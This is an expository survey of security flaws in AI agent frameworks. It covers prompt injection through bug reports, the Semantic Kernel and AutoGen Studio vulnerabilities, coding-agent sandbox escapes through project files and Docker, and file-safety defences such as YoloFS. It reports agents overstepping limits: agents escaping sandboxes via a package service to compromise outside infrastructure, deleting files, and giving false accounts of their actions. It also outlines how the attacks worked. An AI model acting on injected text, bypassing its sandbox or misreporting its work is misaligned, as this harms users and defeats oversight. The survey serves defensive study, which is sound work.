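# Security weaknesses in AI agent frameworks: trust boundaries, unbounded recursion and agents that change their own constraints

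## How agent frameworks work and where their trust boundaries lie

An agent framework is software that runs a language model in a loop and connects it to tools, memory and other agents. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The framework acts on some of that text by opening files, running commands and calling web services, and it returns the results to the model. Coding assistants, browsing agents and the personal assistants that people message from their phones all depend on such software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, calls this layer the harness and treats it as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because an agent's actions pass through it. For the same reason, a fault there can affect every application that uses the framework.

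### One request through the agent loop

Suppose someone files a bug report in a public code repository, saying that the program crashes when a user uploads an empty file. The maintainer, who is in charge of the project, asks an agent to fix it.

The framework first assembles the context, a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, the maintainer's message, a description of each available tool and any notes from earlier sessions. It passes this text to the model, which usually responds with a tool call, a structured passage that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here, the call requests the bug report. The framework fetches the report and appends it to the context. This completes one turn of the agent loop, in which the model repeatedly chooses an action and the framework performs it and returns the result.

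On later turns the model requests the source file, then an edit, then a run of the project's tests. If the tests fail, the framework adds the error message to the context and the model tries again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or something outside the model stops it. During the loop, the framework may save a note to memory, for example that the tests need a certain setting, and load that note into the context the next time someone asks the agent for help.

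The model only produces text. Ordinary program code determines whether that text leads to an action, such as reading or changing a file, so much of agent security depends on what that code checks.

Larger jobs often involve a second agent. A reading agent studies the bug report, finds the faulty lines and writes a recommendation, which an editing agent uses to change the code. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe a proprietary assistant with this design, which their team at IBM Research attacked in a 2025 security test. One or more agents read the report, its comments and a copy of the repository. A judge module picks the best diagnosis, by majority vote or with another model. Editing agents turn the diagnosis into candidate patches, and a judging model selects the one that the assistant posts for the developer to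 review.

### The trust boundaries on that path

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests need checking because they pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The bug-fixing agent crosses five.

One trust boundary lies between outside text and the model. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, and the framework adds its text to the same context as the maintainer's request. This allows prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Eykholt and colleagues found that a person with no right to change the code could steer the agent this way. When the error trace in an issue contradicted the actual code, the agent often trusted the issue. Some of the instructions were invisible to the maintainer, because GitHub displays a formatted version of each issue while the agent read the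 raw text. The development team had argued that a user who tags an issue for the agent consents to whatever the agent then does, but that is a weak defence when the user cannot see what the agent will read.

**Model output to tool.** A tool call's arguments may contain the stranger's wording, so the tool needs its own check. The assistant in the IBM test checked each command against a list of permitted ones, which its developers had drawn from commands common in benchmark runs. Some of the permitted commands were everyday utilities with lesser-known features that start other programs, and the testers used those features to run arbitrary code. The developers had assumed that a command's name limits what it can do.

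**Sandbox to host.** A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. The host is the computer outside the sandbox, including its files, credentials and other programs. In this case, the sandbox restricted very little. From inside the assistant's container, the testers connected to an outside server and reached cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. A false bug report in one project could expose the code of another. The company's monitoring missed the activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

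**Agent to agent.** The recommendation that reaches the editing agent looks like internal traffic, but its content may come from whoever filed the bug report. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe a general pattern in which one agent builds a request from untrusted data and another executes it without the earlier context that might have revealed the problem. They compiled their list of threats with the help of generative AI and an expert reviewer, so it is more a catalogue of plausible faults than a record of attacks. The IBM test does support this threat, because false details in a bug report changed the diagnosis that the editing stage worked from.

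**Agent to its own settings.** Operating constraints are the settings, permissions, instructions and limits that define what an agent may do. Frameworks often keep these constraints in files, and an agent that can write files may be able to change them. Eykholt and colleagues found this in the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw typically runs with its user's full privileges, its main session has no sandbox by default, and it can access its own configuration and source code. They write that an injection could, in theory, make it disable its own security features.

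Memory is also part of this boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Google, Nvidia and three American universities, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let an untrusted document plant instructions in the app's saved memories. The paper reports that after reading the document once, the app kept sending the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

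### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

SQL injection is an older, similar problem in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the program's command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, so it processes the maintainer's request and the stranger's report in the same way.

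Frameworks tag each passage as coming from the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool, and model developers train models to give these roles different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of a passage's role follows its tag. They placed identical web text inside each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a token. Because the text was the same in every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

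They then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation with one open model. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as coming from the user, so style mattered more than the label. The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion about the source was lowest and 70% where it was highest. An agent may therefore give a bug report the maintainer's authority because it sounds like the maintainer. This fits the judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful practice but create no hard security boundary.

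Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) prove in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that, under certain assumptions, better training cannot completely close the gap. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the best possible detector that tells them apart from one internal representation has an error rate of ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, this detector still errs 5% of the time.

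Overlap is certain in the raw encoding of words, because "the" receives the same vector in an instruction as in a bug report. In deeper layers, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. The proof depends heavily on this assumption, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues are a reason to accept it. The proof also relies on the fact that training uses finitely many examples, while an attacker can re-encode the same content in endlessly many ways, so training cannot guarantee that the model will treat every version the same. The theorem does not cover systems in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

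However, attacks rarely succeeded in the tests Anthropic has reported for its recent models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 shows similar or better results on every injection test it reports, but that model also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

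These gains are real and worth having, but they don't guarantee protection. An attacker can file bug reports on hundreds of projects and keep changing the wording. Ye and colleagues point to earlier models that had near-perfect benchmark scores, yet human attackers defeated them almost every time. David C prudently recommends judging the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Any tool call the bug-fixing agent makes after reading the attacker's report could be one the attacker chose.

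### Complete mediation and least privilege

If the model may pass on an attacker's request, the decisive checks have to run outside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats any program it runs. A reference monitor sits between the model and its tools. It is code that compares each requested action with a written policy and permits or rejects it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out two principles for such code in 1975.

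Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. If a framework confines the file-editing tool to the repository but also lets the agent run shell commands that can write anywhere on the disk, the agent can still change files outside the repository, however good the check on the editing tool is.

Least privilege requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. The reading agent needs to read source files, but it doesn't need to write them, reach the internet or hold credentials for other repositories. If an attacker takes control of it through a false bug report, the direct damage is a misleading diagnosis.

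Both principles failed in an incident at OpenAI that involved no outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards off, agents ran in separate sandboxes that restricted their network access. But they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outbound requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how the agents used this service to communicate across sandboxes and reach the internet. They then compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The restrictions covered direct connections but not the indirect path through the package service, which could do far more than deliver packages.

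Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than its definition suggests. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what agents can do through each other. For example, an agent that cannot write to a repository can still affect it if an editing agent acts on its recommendations. Similarly, an agent that cannot open a secret file may be able to approve another agent's request to open it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls least privilege necessary against prompt injection, but says it needs a further layer that separates instructions from data. A reference monitor also enforces the policy it is given, even if that policy is bad.

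### Three weaknesses

Eykholt and colleagues call agents that can execute code "effectively unbounded, self-modifying programs". Unbounded execution and self-modification are two of the three weaknesses that recur in agent frameworks. The third, exposed files and code execution, arises when model output reaches a command line, code interpreter or file path without an adequate check, or when sandboxed code can still reach the host. Semantic Kernel and AutoGen Studio, two Microsoft products for building agents, had faults of this kind. In the running example, such a fault turns a stranger's bug report into a program running on the maintainer's computer.

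An agent can repeat the same steps indefinitely, even without an attacker, if it has no effective limit. An effective limit is fixed, covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on the model's decision to stop. Suppose the tests fail because a server is down. The model edits the code, runs the tests and, when they fail, edits again, and every turn costs money. Limiting the editing agent to twenty turns does little to restrict the total if the reading agent can respond to each failure by starting a new editing agent with a fresh count. Researchers have looked for loops without an effective limit in 6,549 agent projects.

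An agent that can edit its own operating constraints puts the remaining protections at risk. If the list of permitted commands is in a repository file, a change to it looks like any other edit, and the same file may also contain the turn limit. The agent could change these settings after a prompt injection or because they blocked its task.

### Framework flaws, misconfiguration and model errors

Suppose the bug-fixing agent deletes a file outside the repository. If the framework's developers documented that the framework confines the agent to the repository, but its check had a gap, the flaw is in the framework. Every application that relies on the check has the same gap, the framework's developers must fix it, and the flaw may receive a CVE, a public identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability. If the check worked but the application's developer had granted access to the whole disk,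 the application was misconfigured, and a new release of the framework would not fix it.

A model error is a wrong choice by the model, whether it misread the task or followed an injected instruction. Under the definition in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, "a prohibited action blocked before execution is not a security violation". If a model error deletes a file outside the repository, a check must therefore also have been missing or too permissive. If the agent instead ruins a source file it was supposed to edit, no permission rule would have prevented the damage, and the remedies are tests, review and a better model.

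Defaults can make it hard to tell a flaw from a misconfiguration. The second product in the IBM tests, a hosted platform for building agents, ran its users' Python code with minimal restrictions, on the assumption that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Eykholt and colleagues found containers with unrestricted outbound connections, internal certificates and data from earlier runs. Users of a hosted service can hardly fix these problems themselves. OpenClaw has the opposite problem because it offers so many controls. Its permission rules can apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, and complicated rules determine which one prevails. A user can write a policy that passes the program's own audit but still allows what the user meant to forbid.

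## Semantic Kernel and AutoGen Studio: model output that reached code and host files

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents and adding language models to applications. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published a detailed account of two flaws its security researchers had found in the framework. In both, a value the model wrote into a tool call reached a sensitive operation on the host without an adequate check. The CVE entries and fixes had been public since February, so users had about eleven weeks to upgrade before the details appeared.

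### A search filter that became program code

CVE-2026-26030 affected the Python version's in-memory vector store, which keeps records in working memory and finds those closest in meaning to a query. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework discards hotels in other cities and ranks the rest by similarity.

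To discard them, the framework inserted the city into the text of a one-line Python function and ran the result as code. This is safe only if the city is just a name, but the model supplies it, and anyone whose text the model reads may influence that value. A value with the right punctuation became part of the program, crossing the trust boundary between model output and tool. The code ran on the host without a sandbox, so an attacker needed nothing else to run their own code there.

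The developers had foreseen the danger, so before running a filter, the framework checked that it was a single small function, searched it for a list of dangerous names and withheld Python's built-in functions from it. Microsoft's researchers got past all these checks. Their hostile code fitted inside a single small function, and the list omitted some names that can load system modules. Withholding the built-in functions did little to help, because Python code can reach the rest of the language through the type of even an ordinary value. The developers had assumed that they could list everything dangerous in advance, which is unreliable in such a flexible language. In the demonstration, one prompt started the calculator program on the agent's computer, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could have started a different program.

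Version 1.39.4 of the Python package switched to an allowlist. A filter may now contain only comparisons, arithmetic and similar safe elements, call only approved functions, and use no name except that of the record it is checking. A list of forbidden attributes remains as an extra layer. Earlier versions are vulnerable if an agent's search tool uses the store's filter in its default configuration and an attacker can get text into the model's input.

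The official CVE record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives the flaw 10 on the standard ten-point severity scale. Microsoft's vulnerability database (2026) has the same ratings for difficulty and damage but gives a score of 9.9, which is what the scale's formula yields. Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how many victims there were. Microsoft judged exploitation unlikely, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation on 20 February.

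### A file-transfer function outside the sandbox

CVE-2026-25592 involved a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. Applications need to move files in and out, so the plugin includes upload and download functions, which run on the host.

In the edition for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, the developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool, so the framework described it to the model along with its parameters, including the path on the host where the file should be saved. No code checked that path. This would have been careless but tolerable if only the application's own code could call the function, but marking it as a tool let the model call it too.

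The sandbox worked throughout, and the code running inside it never reached the host. But the download function ran outside the sandbox and could write wherever the agent's process could. Once the model chose the destination, a prompt injection could control both where a file was written and what it contained, because the agent could create any file inside the sandbox. Microsoft's researchers had a file copied to a folder whose programs Windows starts when the user next signs in, which gave them control of the host without exploiting a flaw in the container software. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet through a package service had used a similar gap.

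The upload function had the reverse fault in both the .NET and Python editions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injection could make the agent copy passwords or keys into the sandbox. The presence of this fault in both editions may explain why sources disagree about which versions are affected. Microsoft's post and the CVE record, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), list only .NET versions before 1.71.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, also lists Python versions before 1.39.3. Python users who upgrade to 1.39.4 for the search flaw will also be past the versions OSV lists here. MITRE and OSV again give different scores, 10 and 9.9, for identical ratings.

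Version 1.71.0 removed the mark, so the model can no longer call the download function. This alone stops the attack that Microsoft demonstrated. But a developer could still write code that passes a path chosen by the model to the function, so the patch also works out each path's true location and compares it with a list of permitted directories. According to the security firm Miggo, developers must now enable file operations and name those directories. For people who could not upgrade at once, the workaround listed in MITRE's record is a filter that checks the path in every upload or download call. This filter is a small reference monitor, and it has to cover both functions to be of much use.

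### A local service that accepted requests from its own machine

AutoGen Studio is an interface for trying out agents built with AutoGen, a multi-agent framework from Microsoft Research. On 18 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in AutoGen Studio, called AutoJack, in which the hostile value did not have to pass through the model.

AutoGen Studio ran a local service that started tool servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Each request specified a program to start, and the service started it without checking that it was a tool server. The developers relied on a rule that accepted only requests from the same machine. They had also exempted the service from the application's login check, intending it to do its own, but never wrote that check. Turning on login therefore protected the rest of the application but not this service.

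A browsing agent undermines the same-machine rule because its browser runs on the same computer as the service. Microsoft's researchers built an agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a page they controlled. A script on the page contacted the service, which started the calculator under the developer's account. The user did nothing after submitting the address. Microsoft calls the agent a confused deputy, an old term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

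Microsoft's explanation of why the attack worked through the agent's browser is puzzling. Browsers normally report which site a script came from, and Microsoft says this would have blocked the attack if a person had opened the page in an ordinary browser. It says pages opened by the agent "inherit" the machine's local identity, but an automated browser should report the page's site in the same way. The demonstration did reach the service, so the practical warning holds even if the explanation is incomplete.

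The fix keeps the launch details on the server and accepts only session identifiers that already exist there. It also puts the MCP service behind the normal login check, which helps only where the developer has turned login on. Neither change limits which programs an authorised caller can start, though Microsoft recommends that developers building on AutoGen use an allowlist of programs.

The flaw affected only pre-release code. Microsoft says that the vulnerable service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages, and that only developers who built the program from its main GitHub branch before the repair were exposed. Microsoft inspected the published version, 0.4.2.2, and found no trace of the service. The Hacker News (2026) also reports that the flaw does not affect everyone who installs the package. Anyone running a development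 build should confirm that it includes the repair.

### Vulnerabilities in which the model carries the attack

These cases differ in how much the model contributes. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities from conventional flaws in AI software. It defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as "a software vulnerability triggered by the action of LLMs". The model may write code or a query that a program then runs, choose a tool or the tool's arguments, or produce output that a program displays or interprets unsafely. If an attacker can exploit the flaw without any such action, as when a program loads a malicious model file, the flaw is conventional.

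The file-transfer flaw fits the definition well, because it let the model choose the destination. The search flaw fits in the hotel agent, but Microsoft's database entry describes an application that lets users submit filter text directly, with no model involved. Whether the search flaw fits therefore depends on the application. AutoGen Studio is a borderline case, because the model only opened a page, which the user may have asked it to do.

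To see how common such vulnerabilities are, Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Five researchers traced how each attack worked and judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities to be unrelated to language models. The remaining 116 consisted of 75 conventional flaws in software built around models and 41 vulnerabilities that needed the model's action. In 20 of those 41, the model's output ran as code, and in seven it ran as a database query. Seven more involved the model's choice of tools or arguments, and in the last seven, software displayed or interpreted its output unsafely.

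Of these 41 vulnerabilities, 51.2% were rated critical. The paper gives conflicting figures for how far this exceeds the share in other groups, and 41 cases from one platform's list are a weak basis for estimating a general rate. The small total also indicates that most recorded flaws in AI software do not depend on a model doing anything.

Ma and colleagues then tested how well AI tools repair these flaws. They paired five repair tools with four models and gave each pairing one attempt per vulnerability. A repair counted only if the program still built, every test attack failed and every test of normal behaviour passed. On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the 75 conventional ones.

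The size of this gap depends on the tool. The best pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 (54%) and 42 of the 75 (56%), so the average is a poor guide to what a strong tool can do. The odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for the LLM-in-the-loop group before adjusting for other factors, such as programming language and severity, and 0.78 times as high after adjusting for all of them together. The paper reports no margin of error for the adjusted figure. The difference is probably real, but part of it seems to come from other features of the cases.

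For every repair tool, the most common failure was a patch that kept the program working but left some version of the attack open. In one case, a program ran database queries written by a model, and a hostile query could create files. The tool's patch blocked every query containing a certain dangerous word, including harmless ones, while the human developers used the database's permission system to forbid file creation. In another case, a tool's patch cleaned the model's output on one route to the screen but missed a second. The human patch followed the principle of complete mediation by cleaning the output at the point of display, whichever route it took.

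Correct patches for the 41 were also larger, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the conventional flaws, although the median patch in both groups changed a single file. Ma and colleagues tested every patch against fixed malicious output, without a live model. Their results therefore apply to the code that receives the model's output and don't measure how easily an attacker could make a model produce such output.

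### Whether these are ordinary injection bugs

Much of this is familiar from older software, including the repairs. MITRE's record lists the search flaw under code injection, which happens when a program pastes outside text into code and runs it. Programmers have known to avoid this for decades. It lists the file-transfer flaw under path traversal, the failure to keep a file path inside its permitted directory. Running a local service without a login check is an old mistake too. Microsoft compares the Semantic Kernel flaws to those of early web applications, which passed user input straight into database queries and file operations.

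David C's warning that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query applies to the model but not to the tool that receives its output. The hotel search could have compared each hotel's city with a plain value, without generating any code. A developer can therefore completely fix this weakness in the tool, even if the model remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

However, developers can't find these bugs just by looking for the usual inputs, and the claim is misleading if it suggests they can. A reviewer can list the forms and requests that bring outside text into a web application, but an agent can receive such text in any document the model reads, and the model can then pass it as an argument to a function that no outsider could call directly. A single annotation on the download function, an internal helper, was enough to let outside text control calls to it, and nothing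 in the function's own code showed a reviewer the change.

The model also rewrites what it reads. A filter on incoming documents may miss a dangerous value because the value need not exist until the model writes it. An attacker could describe the value, or write it in another language, and leave the model to work out the exact text. The reliable place to check is therefore the finished argument the model produces. The same reasoning leads to Microsoft's rule that developers should treat every parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled, which is stricter than the rule most programmers apply to calls between parts of their own software.

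The model can also combine tools that look safe separately. Running code in a sandbox and retrieving a file from it were both legitimate features, but using one after the other, with a destination that no developer had intended, caused the damage. In an older application, an attacker would usually have had to find an existing code path that performed this sequence. An agent framework is designed to let the model choose the next step, so the attacker doesn't need such a path.

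Of these cases, only AutoGen Studio supports the sceptics, because any program that opened web pages on the same machine might have exposed the service. Even a model fully resistant to prompt injection would not have protected a user who asked for a summary of a malicious page. In the Semantic Kernel cases, a more resistant model would have made attacks rarer, but only the repaired code removes the route from a tool argument to the host. After the repair, an injection can still make the hotel agent search the wrong city, because "Rome" and "Paris" are both valid arguments.

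## Sandboxes that left files exposed: hosted services and desktop coding agents

Many agents routinely run code, so an attacker who can steer one can run a program without exploiting a flaw like those in Semantic Kernel. The damage then depends on which files and network addresses the sandbox lets the program reach. In CVE-2026-25592, the Semantic Kernel file-transfer flaw, the sandbox worked, but a function outside it exposed the host. Sandboxes in other products exposed more, sometimes through files that the agent was allowed to change.

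### Two hosted products in IBM's tests

The two products that Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2025 were proprietary and ran on a provider's servers. Such software usually gets stricter reviews than open-source projects do. The team wanted to see whether this made the agents safer, but found much the same weaknesses as in open-source agents.

The bug-fixing assistant had a file browser and a terminal. The testers could read its source code, which they say sped up the work but wasn't necessary. Because the assistant posted detailed replies even when an injection failed, an attacker could refine the wording in their own repository before trying it on somebody else's.

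The terminal's filter checked each command's name, rejected certain options and forbade redirecting output. But it matched text against fixed patterns, and a command on the permitted list skipped the check against the forbidden list, so a forbidden command could get through when attached to a permitted one. A repository's owner faced fewer obstacles, because the assistant copied the whole repository, including any programs in it, into the container where it ran commands.

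A better filter would have helped, but the larger mistake was giving the container access to too much, including outside servers and the cloud storage that held other projects' code. The development team had assumed the cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted other applications. Unlike those applications, which did what their programmers wrote, the assistant ran commands that depended on what strangers put in a bug report.

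The second product let customers assemble chatbots from ready-made tools, including a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model noted that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a debugging interface that ran a customer's Python code without involving the model, so having the model refuse such requests would not have solved the problem.

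These tools were built to run customers' code, so the fault lay in the container, which had an open network and leftover certificates. Its storage also outlasted the session, so one customer could have read what another's agent left behind.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agents' code under accounts with few privileges, allowing outbound connections only to approved addresses and removing sensitive files from containers. They also recommend access rules that depend on the current task, so that an agent fixing a bug in one repository could open only that repository. Such a rule would have protected the other projects' code despite the weak filter.

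### Project files that other programs run

A desktop coding agent runs on the developer's computer, usually in a sandbox that lets it write inside the project folder and protects everything else. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven ways to escape such sandboxes that their firm, Pillar Security, found in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

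The main weakness is that agents can write to the project folder, which holds source code as well as settings and small programs that other software uses to build, test and open the project. Much of that software runs outside the sandbox. In one case, the sandbox allowed Cursor's agent to alter the project's own copy of the Python interpreter. Cursor's Python extension, which was not sandboxed, then ran the altered copy on the host while looking for available interpreters.

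Three more findings work the same way. In Cursor, the agent could write Git settings or hooks (commands that a tool runs automatically at certain moments), and programs outside the sandbox acted on them. In Antigravity, the agent could write a task file that the host later ran. The developers had assumed that an agent confined to the project could not affect the rest of the computer, which was more plausible when people wrote these files and colleagues reviewed them.

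In these four cases, the researchers never touched the sandbox itself, as The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* says, but another Antigravity finding was a fault in the sandbox. On macOS, it blocked only the operations on a list, and the list missed some that could start programs outside the sandbox. Codex had the same flaw as the IBM assistant. It ran a certain Git command without asking because the command's name suggested that it only reads, although its options can make it do more.

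In the last finding, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all let their agents contact Docker, a program that runs containers and has high privileges on the host. An agent could therefore use Docker to do what its sandbox forbade, much as OpenAI's agents had used a package service to reach the internet.

Cohen and colleagues list all the Cursor and Codex flaws, including the Docker problem, as fixed. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their priority because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. For the first, it noted that an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing an injection. This is not very reassuring, since developers routinely open other people's repositories.

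It is hard to list every file that can start a program, so rules that stop an agent from writing to such files can miss some. Cursor already had rules based on file paths, but they did not prevent one of the Git findings because a Git directory can have a name other than `.git`. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program, running the programs that read it under the agent's own restrictions where possible, and recording which files the agent wrote. Pillar sells a product that keeps such records, so its support for them calls for some caution, but the vendors' fixes support the findings themselves.

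### What went wrong in 290 public reports

Agents also damage files when nobody is attacking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 frameworks. Most came from GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm to a user, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm.

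In the first two groups, 44% of cases involved overwritten or corrupted files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the project folder. Among reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. Among those that recorded whether the user got the data back, 40% described a permanent loss, though sometimes only a partial one.

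Zhong and colleagues then sorted the causes in all 290 reports. One report could have several.

| Where the cause lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Action did not match what the user wanted | 130 |
| Model | Model ignored an instruction, or the instruction dropped out of its context | 56 |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Framework | Safeguards failed | 147 |
| Framework | Fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
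| User | User had let the agent act without approval | 80 |
| User | Approval request did not show what the command would do | 31 |

Prompt injection appears in only 7% of the reports. The true share may well be higher, because people notice and report a deleted folder, but a stolen key can go unnoticed for months. The counts also can't show which framework is safest, because popular products attract more reports. In one mundane error, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory.

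The most common safeguard failure, in 77 reports, was a breach of complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. The framework checked its own file tools, but the agent could bypass those checks with a shell command. Filters on shell commands failed in 52 reports because they inspected a command's text and not its effect. For example, a rule that blocks one deletion command doesn't block the many other ways to delete a file.

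Sandboxes caused trouble in 41 reports, often because they were too strict rather than too lax. They blocked test suites and builds that needed files outside the sandbox, and the framework then offered to rerun the command without it. After repeated offers, some users turned the sandbox off. Other strict protections can also lead users to disable them. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

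Zhong and colleagues trace all this to two gaps. The information gap is that neither the user nor the agent can reliably tell what a command will do, or has done, to files. For example, a user asked to approve a build command isn't told that a script inside one of the project's dependencies will read their private keys. The control gap is that existing safeguards can't reliably prevent or reverse the harm.

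### Staged changes, snapshots and permission on demand

Their remedy is YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real disk. (Developers say an agent is in "YOLO mode" when it runs without asking for approval.) Every command the agent issues runs on top of YoloFS, so YoloFS treats shell commands the same way as built-in file tools.

YoloFS first stages the agent's changes. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and shows the agent the files as though the change had already happened. The real files stay as they were until the user reviews the list of changes and commits them, which the agent cannot do. YoloFS stores the contents of changed files apart from the record of which path leads to which contents, so renaming a large file changes only the record. OverlayFS, a common Linux tool for layering changes over existing files, normally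 copies the whole file when it is renamed.

After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. A snapshot is only a marker in a log of changes, so ordinary file access doesn't slow down as snapshots accumulate. The log also keeps abandoned changes, so the user can see what went wrong.

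Neither mechanism can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also uses progressive permission. Each path has a rule that allows access, forbids it, permits reading only, or asks the user before any access or before a write. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. When a command needs the user's permission to access a file, YoloFS pauses the command, names the file and waits for an answer. If none comes, it refuses access. The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule, so they don't have to predict everything the agent will need at the start. YoloFS accepts rule changes only from the user.

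Zhong and colleagues tested the design on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, in one case because it assumed that deleting the source folder was a normal part of deployment. Those changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

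It is unknown whether a user would have done so, because a program stood in for the user throughout. The team also kept the projects tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, to make unexpected effects easier to detect. A bad deletion would be much harder to spot among several hundred legitimate changes. Staging replaces many small approvals with one large one, which people can also give carelessly.

In a second test, of 112 simple file operations, Claude Code succeeded in 99% of tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, using its own sandbox, succeeded in every task and also averaged 0.4 questions. But when Codex asked to run a command outside its sandbox, it showed the user the command but not the files it could affect.

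On a one-gigabyte file, YoloFS read and wrote within about 2% of the ordinary disk's speed, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. YoloFS must still copy an existing file the first time the agent opens it for writing. It runs only on Linux, and it covers only files, so it can't recall an email or restore a remote database.

Staging should also weaken the attacks that Pillar found, though Zhong and colleagues did not test this. A Python extension outside YoloFS would keep using the original interpreter until the user committed the agent's changes. If the user committed an altered interpreter without checking it, it would be as dangerous as before. A privileged service such as Docker would need its own restriction, because its changes would go straight to the real disk.

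### Three isolation designs and their costs

Keeping files out of an agent's reach protects them from damage but also prevents the agent from working on them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three designs that balance protection and access differently. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It can't reach the user's own files there, which is very safe but rules out work on a project stored on the user's computer.

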